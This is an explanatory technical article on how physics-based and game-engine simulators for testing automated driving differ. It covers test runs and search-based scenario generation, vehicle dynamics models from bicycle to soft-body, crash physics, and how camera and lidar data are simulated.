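# Physics-based and game-engine simulators for testing automated driving: how their results differ

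## What the two kinds of simulator are and how a test runs in them

A driving simulator for automated vehicles is a program that models a road, its traffic and a car so that engineers can test driving software without a physical vehicle. The software may be a single function that warns the driver of a pedestrian, or a complete system that steers and brakes by itself. Engineers call it the *driving system under test*, and they call the simulated car it is tested on the *ego vehicle*.

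Researchers often sort these simulators into two kinds. *Physics-based simulators*, such as PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, are engineering tools built around mathematical models of vehicles and sensors. *Game-engine simulators*, such as CARLA and BeamNG, run on the kind of software used to draw and animate video games. Whether physics-based simulators match a real car's behaviour more closely, and game engines produce better images, as one might expect, depends on what each simulator computes during a test and which of those computations affect the result.

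### Why developers test in simulation

Serious crashes are rare per mile, so a fleet has to drive very far before its crash record is good evidence of how safe it is. *A Survey of Simulators for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of 215 billion miles for a statistically significant validation. The robotaxi company Waymo had logged 20 million miles on public roads and 15 billion in simulation by 2019, according to *A Survey on Simulators for Testing Self-Driving Cars* (Kaur, Taghavi and colleagues, 2021). "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans..." (Fortune, November 2026) reported that Waymo's driverless cars had passed 270 million road miles by June 2026, which is about an eighth of one percent of 215 billion.

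The distance required is only one problem with road testing. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *GarchingSim* that ordinary traffic is repetitive, so extra miles add few unusual situations. Testers can't ethically create those situations by sending people out in front of cars. In a simulator, developers can repeat the same encounter with a pedestrian a thousand times, changing one parameter after each run.

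Simulation has become the normal way to test automated driving. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) calls it the "de facto approach" because time, resources and law limit physical tests. Li and colleagues report that simulators were used to verify nearly half of the automated-driving methods published in *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Transportation Systems* in 2022. Kaur and colleagues write that simulation testing is "only as good as the simulator used for testing".

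### One run, from scenario to verdict

A pedestrian crossing in front of a car is a good example because researchers have used this scenario to test two very different systems. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, tested PeVi, an industrial supplier's vision-based function that warns the driver of pedestrians. Ebadi, Moghadam and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection*, tested Apollo, a full self-driving stack from the Chinese company Baidu. The pedestrian crosses from the right in both tests.

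A run starts from a *scenario*, a script that fixes the road, the weather, and where everyone starts and how fast they move. Borg and colleagues held the street constant and varied five numbers:

- the car's speed, from 1 to 25 m/s
- the pedestrian's starting distance ahead of the car, from 20 to 85 m
- the pedestrian's starting distance to the side, from 2 to 15 m
- the pedestrian's direction, from 40 to 160 degrees
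- the pedestrian's speed, from 1 to 5 m/s

In one test within those ranges, the car drives at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The pedestrian starts 45 m ahead of it and 3.5 m to the right of its centre line, and walks straight across at 1 m/s. If neither reacts, the car hits the pedestrian after three seconds.

The simulator advances simulated time in short intervals called *time steps*. If the step is 40 milliseconds, the interval at which Pro-SiVIC sent data to PeVi, the car travels 0.6 m per step at 15 m/s. In each step the simulator calculates what the car's sensors would register from their current position, such as a camera image or radar echoes, and passes these readings to the driving system, which usually runs as a separate program. The driving system looks for objects in the data, decides what to do and sends back a command, such as hard braking. The simulator applies the command to its model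 of the car, works out the car's new speed and position, moves the pedestrian, and calculates the next sensor readings from the changed scene. If the car brakes at 6 m/s², its speed falls from 15 to 14.76 m/s in one step, and the next image shows the pedestrian from very slightly farther away than if the car had not braked.

This feedback, in which the system's commands change what its sensors register next, makes a test a *closed-loop simulation*. Apollo's runs were fully closed-loop. PeVi's were not quite, because PeVi only displays a warning and the simulated car drives on regardless. Some set-ups also leave out the sensors. Ebadi and colleagues had the simulator give Apollo the exact positions of objects, which is called *ground-truth perception*, so their runs tested how Apollo responds to a pedestrian but not whether it can detect one.

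The simulator writes a log throughout the run. For every time step, Borg and colleagues recorded the distance between the car and the pedestrian, and the distance between the pedestrian and PeVi's warning area, a rectangle in front of the car whose size depends on the car's speed. They also recorded the *time to collision*, the number of seconds until impact if the car and pedestrian keep their present velocities. At the start of the example, this is 45 / 15 = 3 seconds. The run ends when the car has driven 100 m or passed the pedestrian, or when the pedestrian has finished crossing.

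The last step is the *verdict*, which is pass or fail against a stated safety requirement. Ebadi and colleagues failed Apollo whenever the car hit a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues used a less direct rule, because a warning function cannot prevent a crash on its own. They called a scenario critical if it ended in a collision or a near miss, defined as a gap of 1 m or less or a time to collision of 0.5 seconds or less. They counted a safety violation only when a scenario was critical and PeVi had failed to detect the pedestrian, so a collision after PeVi had detected the pedestrian did not count.

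Small changes in a simulator can change a test's result. If the system in the example brakes when the time to collision is 2 seconds, the car is 30 m away, needs 18.75 m to stop at 6 m/s², and stops with 11 m to spare. If the system recognises the pedestrian twenty steps later, only 18 m remain and the car hits the pedestrian at 3 m/s. With the same late reaction but a different model of tyres and brakes, the result changes again. At 6.5 m/s² the car stops 0.7 m short, which is a near miss, and at 7 m/s² it stops 1.9 m short, so the scenario is no longer critical. The simulator may also cause the late reaction itself, if its rendered pedestrian is harder to recognise than a real one.

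### Searching for the runs that fail

Developers want to know under what conditions a system fails, but each run tests only one set of conditions. Testing ten values for each of the five numbers above would take 100,000 runs. At about ten seconds per run, the time Ebadi and colleagues needed, a computer would take eleven and a half days to test one street with one pedestrian.

*Search-based testing* replaces the grid with an optimiser. A *fitness function* measures, from the log of each run, how close the run came to breaking the requirement, and the optimiser uses the results to choose the next scenarios. Borg and colleagues used three fitness functions: the smallest distance from car to pedestrian, the smallest distance from pedestrian to warning area, and the smallest time to collision during the run. Their optimiser was NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that minimises several quantities at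 once. It kept a population of ten scenarios, selected the more dangerous ones, combined and slightly altered their parameter values to produce new scenarios, and repeated this for 150 minutes.

Ebadi and colleagues folded their aims into a single number to minimise:

$$E = D - J - 1000A$$

$D$ is the distance between the ego vehicle and the other road users, summed over all time steps. $J$ is the length of the ego vehicle's journey, and $A$ is the number of accidents. The journey term discourages scenarios in which the car barely moves, and the factor of 1000 weights crashes heavily. In 200 runs, this search triggered twice as many collisions as randomly chosen scenarios did. The comparison covers one street and one driving system, so the factor of two may not hold for others.

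Both methods take their numbers from the simulator's log, so the simulator's internals influence both which scenarios the search visits and what verdict each one gets. For example, $D$ is a sum over time steps, so halving the step length in the log roughly doubles $D$ for the same encounter but leaves $J$ and $A$ unchanged. The optimiser would then give more weight to closeness and less to crashes, even though the traffic is the same.

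### Where the two labels come from

The contrast between physics-based and game-engine simulators, as applied to PreScan and its rivals, goes back to one sentence in the background section of a December 2020 paper by Borg and colleagues. They gave Pro-SiVIC and PreScan as examples of simulators that rely on physics-based modelling. For game engines, they named no product but cited two earlier testing papers by Alessio Gambi and colleagues. In 2021, Ebadi and colleagues, including Borg, wrote nearly the same sentence, but listed PreScan, Pro-SiVIC and SVL under physics-based models and BeamNG and CARLA under game engines. Neither group gave a criterion for the sorting or drew any conclusion from it.

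The word "physics-based" has a commercial life too: Siemens markets PreScan under it, according to *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025). The five products look like this in late 2026:

| Simulator | Maker | Original purpose | Rendering | Source of the car's physics | Licence | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | TASS International, now Siemens | Design and testing of driver-assistance systems | Unreal Engine for its physics-based camera | Simulink models; users can plug in their own | Commercial | Active: version 2606, July 2026 |
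| Pro-SiVIC | CIVITEC, then ESI Group, now Keysight | Simulation of perception sensors | 3D scenes from its own catalogue of roads | Its own internal models | Commercial | Unclear: no public trace of a release after 2018.0 |
| SVL (also LGSVL) | LG Electronics | Testing of outside driving stacks such as Apollo and Autoware | Unity | Unity | Open source | LG stopped work on January 1, 2022 |
| CARLA | Computer Vision Center and partners | Open research on automated driving | Unreal Engine 4.26 or 5.5 | PhysX (with 4.26) or Chaos (with 5.5) | Open source | Active: 0.9.16 (September 2025) alongside 0.10.0 (December 2024) |
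| BeamNG.tech | BeamNG | Research edition of the driving game BeamNG.drive | The game's own engine | BeamNG's own soft-body engine | Free for non-commercial academic use; companies must ask | Active: version 0.40, November 2026 |

PreScan reached version 2606 on July 13, 2026, according to Siemens' *autonomous driving* news page. Its main new feature, described in Siemens' *Python in the loop*, lets engineers run whole simulations from Python. BeamNG released version 0.40 on November 23 (BeamNG, 2026).

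The French transport research institute IFSTTAR spun off CIVITEC, the first maker of Pro-SiVIC, in 2009, according to MCADCafe's *ESI Group to acquire CIVITEC*. ESI Group acquired the product when it bought CIVITEC, and Keysight, an American maker of test equipment, has since bought ESI Group. Borg and colleagues used version 2018.0 of Pro-SiVIC. There is no public notice that it has been discontinued.

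CARLA exists in two branches. MattRoweEAIF (2024) announced the newer one for the project's team in *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!* and expected both to coexist for the foreseeable future, because much of the older branch's content had not been moved across. Development of the older branch continued. In *CARLA 0.9.16 Release*, MattRoweEAIF (2025) announced support for left-hand traffic and a link to an NVIDIA neural rendering system. In April 2026, CARLA's news page listed nothing newer. A paper that reports results "in CARLA" may therefore have used either of two physics engines, and only the version number shows which.

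Old experiments are harder to repeat in SVL. When LG suspended development, it promised to keep the project's web services running only until the end of June 2022, and the last version of the simulator needs a cloud service to supply its maps and vehicles. Volunteers built *SORA SVL*, a substitute cloud that runs on the user's own computer, which keeps the old simulator usable but is not really a successor to it.

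### Why the labels mislead

Ebadi and colleagues class CARLA as a game-engine simulator and SVL as a physics-based one, but SVL also runs on a game engine. Zhou and colleagues describe it as built on the Unity game engine, and *eCAV* (2025) lists it with CARLA as an example of a game-engine simulator.

The term "physics-based" can also mislead readers about BeamNG, which develops its own soft-body physics engine. In that engine, a car's structure can bend and crumple, whereas a rigid-body engine moves the car as a set of stiff parts. A reader who took the term literally might well put BeamNG first among the physics-based simulators.

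PreScan, the standard example of an engineering tool, also contains a game engine. Siemens' *Two new major physics based sensors in Simcenter Prescan 2019.1* announced a "Physics Based Camera" that runs on Unreal, the engine family that CARLA also uses. Borg and colleagues used version 2019.1 in their comparison of two "physics-based" simulators but did not record which of its camera models they chose, so a game engine may have rendered the images. The camera has since moved to Unreal Engine 5, according to Siemens' *Extending Simcenter Prescan’s sensor quality for real-world scenarios simulation*. More recently, Siemens has connected PreScan's radar model to Midgard, another company's rendering platform, which also runs on Unreal.

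"Physics-based" describes how a program calculates something, and "game engine" describes where part of its code comes from. A program can be both, and most of these simulators are. Sorting them by original purpose separates PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, which were made for engineers, from BeamNG, which grew out of a game, but it also puts CARLA, a game-engine simulator written for driving research from the start, in the same group as PreScan and Pro-SiVIC.

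Products under the same label also differ. Borg and colleagues describe PreScan as mostly concerned with the fidelity of its physical and mechanical models, and Pro-SiVIC as specializing in accurate sensor models. Li and colleagues instead sort simulators into six classes by function: traffic flow, vehicle dynamics, scene editing, sensor data, validation of driving strategies, and tools that combine several of these. A tester can use this scheme to see which parts of the loop a product computes, but not how well it computes them.

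### Fidelity, realism and cost

*SimFusion* (2026) defines *fidelity* as how accurately a simulator reproduces sensing, vehicle dynamics and interactions with the environment. It classes both CARLA and BeamNG.tech as high-fidelity, so the game-engine label evidently does not imply low fidelity. A simulator may do well on one part of this definition and badly on another. Accurate tyres matter more than accurate shadows when testing emergency braking on wet roads, but shadows may matter more when testing a camera system.

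*Realism* is how lifelike a simulation looks or feels to a person, and a simulation can have high fidelity without it. PreScan's physics-based radar can output raw signal data that would be unrecognizable to a human viewer, but Siemens reports that the data closely match measurements from real radars. Zhou and colleagues complain that PreScan's scenes are not photo-realistic, which may be true but concerns only how the scenes look. Kaur and colleagues praise the same product for its physics-based calculation of sensor inputs. Vendors blur the distinction further with the phrase "visual fidelity", which generally means that the pictures look better.

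The 2024 release of CARLA used Unreal Engine 5.5, which gave it far more detailed buildings and more natural light and reflections. But at release the weather could not be changed from daylight, so developers who wanted to test in rain or fog had to stay with the older, plainer branch. The new version also peaked at about 25 frames per second in the CARLA team's own tests, and the team recommended a graphics card with at least 16 gigabytes of memory.

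The practical demands of using a simulator are a third thing to consider separately, and they go beyond computing time. Kaur and colleagues argue that an ideal simulator would have both a highly detailed scene and very precise vehicle physics, but that in practice developers have to trade one against the other. CARLA is free to download, but according to *SceneFactory* (2026) its maps take a lot of manual labour to build, and Zhou and colleagues mention that beginners struggle to install it. The vendors of two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, had tied their licences to particular machines at different organisations, so Borg and colleagues had to run them on separate computers, a laptop and a desktop PC.

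## How each simulator moves the car

In every time step, a simulator's *vehicle model* turns the driving system's command into a new position and speed for the ego vehicle. Vehicle models range from four short equations to several thousand springs. The choice of model makes little difference when the car cruises along a dry street, but it can determine the test result when the car brakes as hard as its tyres allow, and it also matters in a crash.

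### Bicycle models

The simplest common model merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, which is why engineers call it a bicycle or *single-track* model. Its *kinematic* version assumes that each wheel rolls exactly where it points. For a car with its rear axle at position $(x, y)$, heading $\psi$, speed $v$, wheelbase $L$ and front wheels steered by an angle $\delta$, the equations are:

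$$\dot x = v\cos\psi, \qquad \dot y = v\sin\psi, \qquad \dot\psi = \frac{v}{L}\tan\delta, \qquad \dot v = a$$

A dot stands for a rate of change, and $a$ is the acceleration that the driving system commands. The equations contain no mass, tyres or friction, so the car makes any turn or stop the system commands. With a wheelbase of 2.7 m and 5 degrees of steering, it follows a circle with a radius of 31 m. At 5 m/s this takes a sideways acceleration of 0.8 m/s², which any car can manage. At 20 m/s it takes 13 m/s², but ordinary tyres on dry asphalt can provide only about 9 m/s². A real car would slide wide, while the simulated one stays on the circle.

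A *dynamic* single-track model adds the missing tyres. A tyre produces sideways force only when it points slightly away from the direction in which it is moving, and the angle between the two is the *slip angle*. If $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the car's forward and sideways speeds, and $l_f$ and $l_r$ are the distances from its centre of gravity to the axles, the front and rear slip angles are:

$$\alpha_f = \delta - \arctan\frac{v_y + l_f\dot\psi}{v_x}, \qquad \alpha_r = -\arctan\frac{v_y - l_r\dot\psi}{v_x}$$

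A tyre model converts these angles into forces $F_f$ and $F_r$. Newton's laws then give the sideways motion and the rotation of a car with mass $m$ and moment of inertia $I_z$:

$$m(\dot v_y + v_x\dot\psi) = F_f\cos\delta + F_r, \qquad I_z\ddot\psi = l_f F_f\cos\delta - l_r F_r$$

The crudest tyre model makes force proportional to slip angle. That works for gentle steering, but it puts no ceiling on grip. Most serious models use some version of the *Magic Formula* of the Dutch engineer Hans Pacejka, which in its basic form has four parameters:

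$$F = D\sin\big(C\arctan(B\alpha - E(B\alpha - \arctan B\alpha))\big)$$

$D$ is the peak force, roughly the friction coefficient times the load on the tyre. The other three parameters shape the curve, which rises steeply, flattens, and then falls as the tyre starts to slide. The formula is called "magic" because it fits measurements well even though nobody derived it from the physics of rubber.

More detailed models treat each wheel separately and add suspension, aerodynamics and the delay before the brakes or steering respond to a command. An open-source race-car model from the Technical University of Munich has 14 degrees of freedom and updates its 35 state variables every 0.8 milliseconds.

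### The rigid-body car of a game engine

Game engines come with ready-made physics for solid objects. Each object is a *rigid body*, which can move and spin but never changes shape. A force $\mathbf{F}$ changes its velocity $\mathbf{v}$, and a torque $\boldsymbol{\tau}$ changes its rate of rotation $\boldsymbol{\omega}$:

$$m\dot{\mathbf{v}} = \sum\mathbf{F}, \qquad \mathbf{I}\dot{\boldsymbol{\omega}} + \boldsymbol{\omega}\times\mathbf{I}\boldsymbol{\omega} = \sum\boldsymbol{\tau}$$

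PhysX, the NVIDIA physics library in the older branch of CARLA, models the car's body as one rigid block. At each wheel, it finds the road surface directly below, calculates how far the suspension spring is compressed, and uses the resulting load to calculate the tyre's grip. The car can therefore pitch, roll and skid, and braking shifts weight onto the front wheels. A single-track model with its centre of gravity at road level cannot reproduce this weight transfer, so the game engine's car model is more complete in this respect.

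A simulated car's accuracy depends on the values of its parameters, such as brake torque and tyre friction. CARLA lets users change a vehicle's physics settings during a run and mark out patches of road with different friction.

CARLA's newer branch uses the Chaos engine, which comes with Unreal Engine 5. Epic Games' *Chaos Vehicles* calls the engine's vehicle system "lightweight". MattRoweEAIF promised more realistic suspension behaviour but gave no measurements. The main city map also gained potholes and speed bumps that affect the car's motion, so both the car and the road may differ between tests in the old and new branches.

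SVL used Unity's physics, and Unity's standard 3D physics engine is also PhysX, so the "physics-based" SVL and the "game-engine" CARLA moved their cars with the same library.

### BeamNG's soft body

BeamNG builds a car out of *nodes*, which are points with mass, and *beams*, which are weightless springs with dampers that connect them. Maul, Mueller and colleagues, four of whom work for BeamNG, describe the engine in *Soft-body Simulation and Procedural Generation*. Their example car has 714 nodes, 4,479 beams and 976 triangles, which the engine uses for collisions and air pressure. Each basic beam pulls or pushes according to:

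$$F = -kx - c\dot x$$

Here $x$ is how far the beam is stretched, $k$ its stiffness and $c$ its damping. A beam can also bend permanently or break once the force passes a threshold. Special types of beam resist compression and stretching differently, as the sidewall of a tyre does. BeamNG models the engine as an abstract source of torque rather than as a soft body, and passes that torque through the drivetrain to the nodes of the wheels.

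Maul and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a flat tyre. They drove a simulated car along a straight road with fixed steering, then let the air out of one tyre at a time. The car drifted in a direction that depended on which tyre was flat, and the engineers did not have to write a special rule for flat tyres. They argue that in a rigid-body simulator, someone would have to adjust the wheel model and the friction by hand to imitate this. They also point out that a rigid-body wheel jumps to the top of a kerb as soon as it touches it, whereas a soft tyre and suspension absorb part of the impact.

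The cost is a very short time step. In *explicit* integration, the usual method for such models, the program calculates the forces at the current moment and holds them constant until the next step. A stiff spring attached to a light node changes its force very quickly, so the node overshoots. For one node of mass $m$ on one undamped spring, with a time step $h$, the common semi-implicit variant of this method gives each new position from the two before it:

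$$x_{n+1} = \Big(2 - \frac{h^2k}{m}\Big)x_n - x_{n-1}$$

The solution stays bounded only if the bracket stays between −2 and 2, which gives the limit:

$$h < \frac{2}{\sqrt{k/m}}$$

With the illustrative values $m$ = 0.5 kg and $k$ = 2,000,000 N/m, the time-step limit is 1 millisecond. At 1.1 milliseconds, the error grows about 2.4-fold per step. A vibration of a thousandth of a millimetre reaches 7 mm after ten steps and about 50 m after twenty, so the simulated car flies apart in about a fiftieth of a second. Each node in the example car has twelve or thirteen beams on average, and their combined stiffness lowers the limit further. By contrast, for one corner of a rigid-body car, with 400 kg resting on a suspension spring of 30,000 N/m, the limit is 0.23 seconds.

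BeamNG runs its physics loop up to 2,000 times a second to stay stable. For the example car, this means about 9 million beam calculations per simulated second. In the company's benchmark, a four-core desktop processor performed 47 million a second with one car, about five times faster than real time. With four cars, the simulation ran 3.8 times faster than real time.

### Outside vehicle models

PreScan users can plug in their own vehicle models from Simulink, a program in which engineers connect equations as blocks, so a reader can't tell how the car behaved just from knowing that it was tested in PreScan. Differences between these models and Pro-SiVIC's internal ones may be one reason the two simulators give different distances for the same scenario.

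CARLA can leave the vehicle physics to a specialist program such as CarSim, a commercial package that car makers have used since the 1990s. As CARLA's *CarSim Integration* explains, CarSim receives the steering, throttle and brake commands, does all the vehicle physics and returns the car's new state. Users need a CarSim licence and a plugin. The instructions specify a plugin for Unreal Engine 4.24, but CARLA's current branch uses 4.26. The link is still in use. *VehDyn* (2026) used CarSim to move the cars and CARLA to render the scenes 30 times a second, with CarSim calculating the motion in smaller time steps between frames.

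The free alternative is Project Chrono, an open-source physics engine. The example in CARLA's *Chrono Integration* uses 2-millisecond steps and loads separate files for the vehicle, tyres and powertrain. The integration doesn't support collisions, so the car reverts to CARLA's default physics when it hits something. In the first release of the newer CARLA branch, the link to Chrono was either disabled or untested.

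Brunner, Ghignone and colleagues (2025) went further in *R-CARLA*, a version of the simulator for autonomous racing. They switched off CARLA's physics and kept only its sensors and graphics. Their own program calculates the car's motion using the dynamic single-track equations with Pacejka tyres, and CARLA draws the car where that program places it.

Li and colleagues consider CarSim and its competitor CarMaker the most reliable vehicle simulators, because their developers have worked closely with car manufacturers and collected a lot of real driving data. Researchers therefore often use CarSim to check other models when they have no real car to measure.

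### Normal driving

The models differ less in everyday driving, when a car uses only a small part of its tyres' grip. *TerrainForge* (2026) compared three ways of predicting how much a real car pitches on hilly roads, using recordings from the Zenseact Open Dataset. Assuming a flat road gave a typical error of 1.03 degrees. A kinematic model that followed the shape of the road cut this to 0.24 degrees. A more detailed model with suspension did no better, at 0.26 degrees, so for predicting pitch, an accurate road mattered more than a more detailed car.

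*TerrainForge* also checks its vehicle model properly, by fitting it to CarSim on one set of manoeuvres and testing it on others. On hills and dips not used for fitting, the model's speed differed from CarSim's by less than 0.01 m/s, and on manoeuvres with steering its sideways position differed by 4 to 11 cm. CarSim is itself a model, though a trusted one, so these results do not show how closely *TerrainForge*'s model matches a real car on a road.

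Nobody seems to have published such a check for the default cars in CARLA, BeamNG, SVL or Pro-SiVIC, either against CarSim or CarMaker or against a full-size passenger car on a test track. Researchers often assume that the simulated cars are accurate. For example, *SensoDat* (2024), a dataset of simulated driving, describes BeamNG as accurately simulating a car's dynamics, but then says only that its creators "conjecture" that the data are as realistic as possible.

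Some simplifications matter even in gentle driving. Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues, who built the Munich race-car model, found that leaving out the delay of the steering and brakes changed the car's path even at low accelerations. A car moving at 20 m/s travels 2 m during a delay of a tenth of a second, however gently it then brakes.

### Braking and cornering at the limit of grip

A car that brakes with all its tyres at the limit stops in a distance of:

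$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

Here $\mu$ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road, and $g$ is 9.81 m/s². Suppose the car brakes from 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a pedestrian standing 25 m ahead. In a simulator with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the car stops in 22.7 m. In a simulator with 0.7, it would need 29.1 m, so it hits the pedestrian at 7.5 m/s. The scene and the moment of braking are the same in both simulators, and both friction values are plausible for asphalt.

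The two simulators give different verdicts only between 18.5 and 21 m/s. Below that range the car stops in time in both, and above it the car hits the pedestrian in both. Two simulators could therefore agree on nearly all randomly chosen scenarios. Search-based testing is more likely to run into disagreements, because an optimiser that moves from safe scenarios towards collisions may well end up in that range. Brake delay can also change the verdict, since a brake that responds 0.12 seconds late uses up the whole margin even with the better tyres.

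The formula also agrees with the CarSim runs in *VehDyn*. Braking distances grew with speed and on slipperier roads, and the road had a larger effect at higher speeds. Different types of vehicle stopped in similar distances, as expected, because mass cancels out of the formula.

CARLA's built-in autopilot seems to brake unrealistically hard at low speed. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) measured a stop from 5 m/s in 0.8 m. That is an average deceleration of 15.6 m/s², which would take a friction coefficient of about 1.6. Even a stopping distance of 1.1 m would require harder braking than ordinary road tyres allow. From 15 m/s, the car stopped in 15.8 m, an average of 7.1 m/s². The researchers call this unrealistic too, but a good car can do it in an emergency stop on a dry road.

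*Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much detail a vehicle model needs. It uses data from a driverless race car that lapped the Monza circuit at up to 267 km/h. The team ran the same control software in simulation with the recorded target path, 30 times with each vehicle model, and measured the largest distance by which the car strayed from its path.

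The full model came within about 0.1 m of the real car on average. Leaving out the shift of weight between the tyres doubled the error to about 0.2 m. The single-track model and the models with simplified tyres were off by 0.3 to 0.4 m, more than 40 percent. Most models predicted that the car would keep to its path better than it really did, which is dangerous in a safety test because it makes the car look safer than it is.

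The team then varied the lap speed and compared each model with the full model. Close to the limit of grip, a 10 percent reduction in tyre grip had over 18 times as much effect as any of the simplifications. At low accelerations, the model with less grip matched the full model most closely. For hard braking and cornering, then, a tester gains more from accurate friction than from a more detailed suspension.

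The experiment is an imperfect guide to ordinary cars. The team tuned the full model to recorded data from the race car but did not retune each simplified version, which might otherwise have come closer. The car was also unusually stiff, and its controller was designed to cope with model errors, so a less robust controller could make the differences larger.

CARLA's default physics has faced a real vehicle in a test by Brunner and colleagues, who used a half-scale autonomous go-kart. They rebuilt its track in the simulator and compared a simulated lap with a real one:

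| Difference from the real lap | CARLA's own physics | Single-track model with Pacejka tyres |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time | 5.48 s | 1.03 s |
| Largest deviation from the planned path | 1.12 m | 0.73 m |
| Average deviation from the planned path | 0.206 m | 0.184 m |

Brunner and colleagues summarise this as a 42 percent smaller gap, but that figure is the average of three percentages. Most of it comes from lap time, and the average deviation barely improved. When they gave the controller the car's exact position instead of an estimate from its sensors, their model's average deviation was further from reality than CARLA's. CARLA was at a disadvantage because its developers designed its physics for city cars. The test shows that the default car can be badly wrong for an unusual vehicle, but it gives little evidence about how accurately CARLA simulates a saloon in town.

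For BeamNG, the nearest equivalent is a test in *Demonstrating HOUND* (2023), which presents a low-cost off-road research car. Its developers drove the car in circles on flat tiles at speeds up to 8 m/s and accelerations up to 7 m/s², collected about 100 seconds of data, and compared BeamNG's predictions with those of two simpler mathematical models. They divided every error by the largest one among the models, so the results can show how the three rank but not how many metres or m/s BeamNG was off by.

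*DynLimit* (2026), a benchmark for driving at the limits of grip, concludes from Sagmeister and colleagues' work that researchers should report the settings of the vehicle, its actuators and the simulation as part of their results.

### Crashes

Most tests of driving systems end at impact, so what happens to the car afterwards doesn't affect the result. Crash physics matters when a tester wants to know how severe the collision was or what the car does after a first, lighter impact.

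The simulators differ most in how they move the car. Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) used both CARLA and BeamNG in *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* and call the two simulators' physics "fundamentally different". CARLA's car is rigid, with no crumple zone to absorb energy, so CARLA can register a collision and the car's speed but cannot calculate how the body would deform.

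BeamNG's deformation is still coarse by the standards of crash engineering. Car makers use the *finite element method*, which divides the structure into small pieces and solves the equations of stress and strain for each. The model in *Development of a 2015 Mid-Size Sedan Vehicle Model*, from George Mason University, has about 2.25 million elements, and its developers compared it with full-scale crash tests. One virtual crash at the BMW Group can take around 30 hours on roughly 300 processors. BeamNG's car has 714 nodes and runs faster than real time on one processor.

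*A novel and fast crash simulation method*, by Bhavinkumar Arya and colleagues, compares the two methods on Formula One tyre barriers. According to the summary in BeamNG's newsletter (BeamNG, 2025), both came close to physical crash tests, but the finite element method was more accurate and the soft-body method needed less computing. The study concerned a barrier, so it doesn't validate the crash behaviour of the cars in BeamNG's library.

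*No, Those Viral BeamNG Crash Test Videos Aren't Realistic*, an article in The Drive, explains that many of BeamNG's cars are not close copies of real vehicles, so even a perfect physics engine would not reproduce a real model's crash. Accurate soft bodies also take work to build. *A game engine's application for passive safety engineering*, a thesis on simulating an airbag in BeamNG, reports that the airbag was stable only after careful tuning and many attempts.

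Modeling the car in detail can also reveal flaws in the simulated road. In one of Birchler and colleagues' BeamNG tests, the speed bumps had sharp edges, unlike the rounded ones on real streets, and damaged the simulated car at speeds that a human driver would consider reasonable.

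## How each simulator produces what the sensors see

After moving the car, the simulator calculates what the car's cameras, lidar and radar would register from the new position. Errors in this sensor data can change a result at any speed, because a system that recognises a pedestrian late also brakes late, whereas errors in the vehicle model matter mostly near the limit of grip.

### Camera images

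A simulated street is a collection of triangles, each with a material that determines its colour and shine. Game engines draw most of it by *rasterisation*. The program projects each triangle onto the image, finds the pixels it covers, and keeps the nearest triangle at each pixel. An object of height $H$ at distance $Z$ takes up this many pixels, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels:

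$$h = \frac{fH}{Z}$$

With $f$ = 1,000, a pedestrian 1.75 m tall is 39 pixels high at 45 m and 88 pixels high at 20 m.

The program then calculates each pixel's colour from the material and the light sources. Rasterisation draws triangles one at a time, so it has to imitate shadows and reflections with separate techniques. A common one copies reflections from the picture the engine has already drawn, so a truck outside the picture can't be reflected in a wet road. *Ray tracing* follows light backwards from each pixel as it bounces between surfaces. It gets such reflections right but needs far more computing. Unreal Engine 5 combines the two methods.

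A real camera also adds errors. If a pixel collects $N$ photons on average, its count varies by about $\sqrt{N}$ from one image to the next. That is 1 percent for 10,000 photons and 10 percent for 100, which is why night images are grainy. Many cameras read out the image row by row. If this takes 20 milliseconds, a car crossing at 15 m/s moves 0.3 m between the first row and the last, and appears to lean.

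Engineering camera models calculate such effects, from the light entering the lens to the raw values of the sensor chip. A game engine normally outputs a finished picture with colours adjusted for viewing on a screen. CARLA lets users set lens distortion, exposure and motion blur, but its standard camera records all rows of the image at the same moment. PreScan's physics-based camera combines the renderer of the Unreal game engine with a model of the camera itself.

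Game engines usually have richer scenes than physics-based simulators, with more varied buildings, clothes, weather and clutter. This matters because a precise lens model is of limited use if the simulated street is nearly empty. Li and colleagues describe how researchers collected images from the video game GTA V after its release in 2013 because it offered advanced rendering, many kinds of weather and a large city.

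### Lidar scans

A lidar fires laser pulses in many directions and times their return. Simulators imitate this by *ray casting*: they extend a straight line from the sensor until it hits a surface. For a sensor at $\mathbf{o}$, a ray in direction $\mathbf{d}$, and a flat surface through the point $\mathbf{p}$ with perpendicular $\mathbf{n}$, the distance is:

$$r = \frac{\mathbf{n}\cdot(\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{o})}{\mathbf{n}\cdot\mathbf{d}}$$

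This distance is exact, whereas a real lidar is off by a few centimetres and gets no return from some dark, wet or glassy surfaces. Simulators therefore add random noise and delete some of the points. By default, CARLA's standard lidar discards 45 percent of its points at random. If a lidar's rays are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically, a pedestrian half a metre wide and 45 m away returns about 18 points before the deletion and about 10 after it, a difference that could determine whether a detector finds the pedestrian.

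CARLA calculates the brightness of each lidar return from the distance $r$ alone, as $e^{-ar}$, where $a$ is the rate at which the air weakens the light. A reflective road sign and a black coat at the same distance therefore come out equally bright. Engineering models usually also account for how strongly each material reflects the laser and the angle at which the ray strikes it.

Real laser beams also have width. A beam that spreads by 3 milliradians is 13.5 cm wide at 45 m, so one pulse can hit both the edge of a pedestrian and the wall behind, and the lidar may report a point between the two. A lidar that turns ten times a second on a car moving at 15 m/s also travels 1.5 m during each sweep, which distorts the scan. A simulator that casts the whole sweep from one position does not reproduce this distortion.

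As with cameras, the game engine's advantage is detail in the scene, since every kerb, bush and rubbish bin in it returns points.

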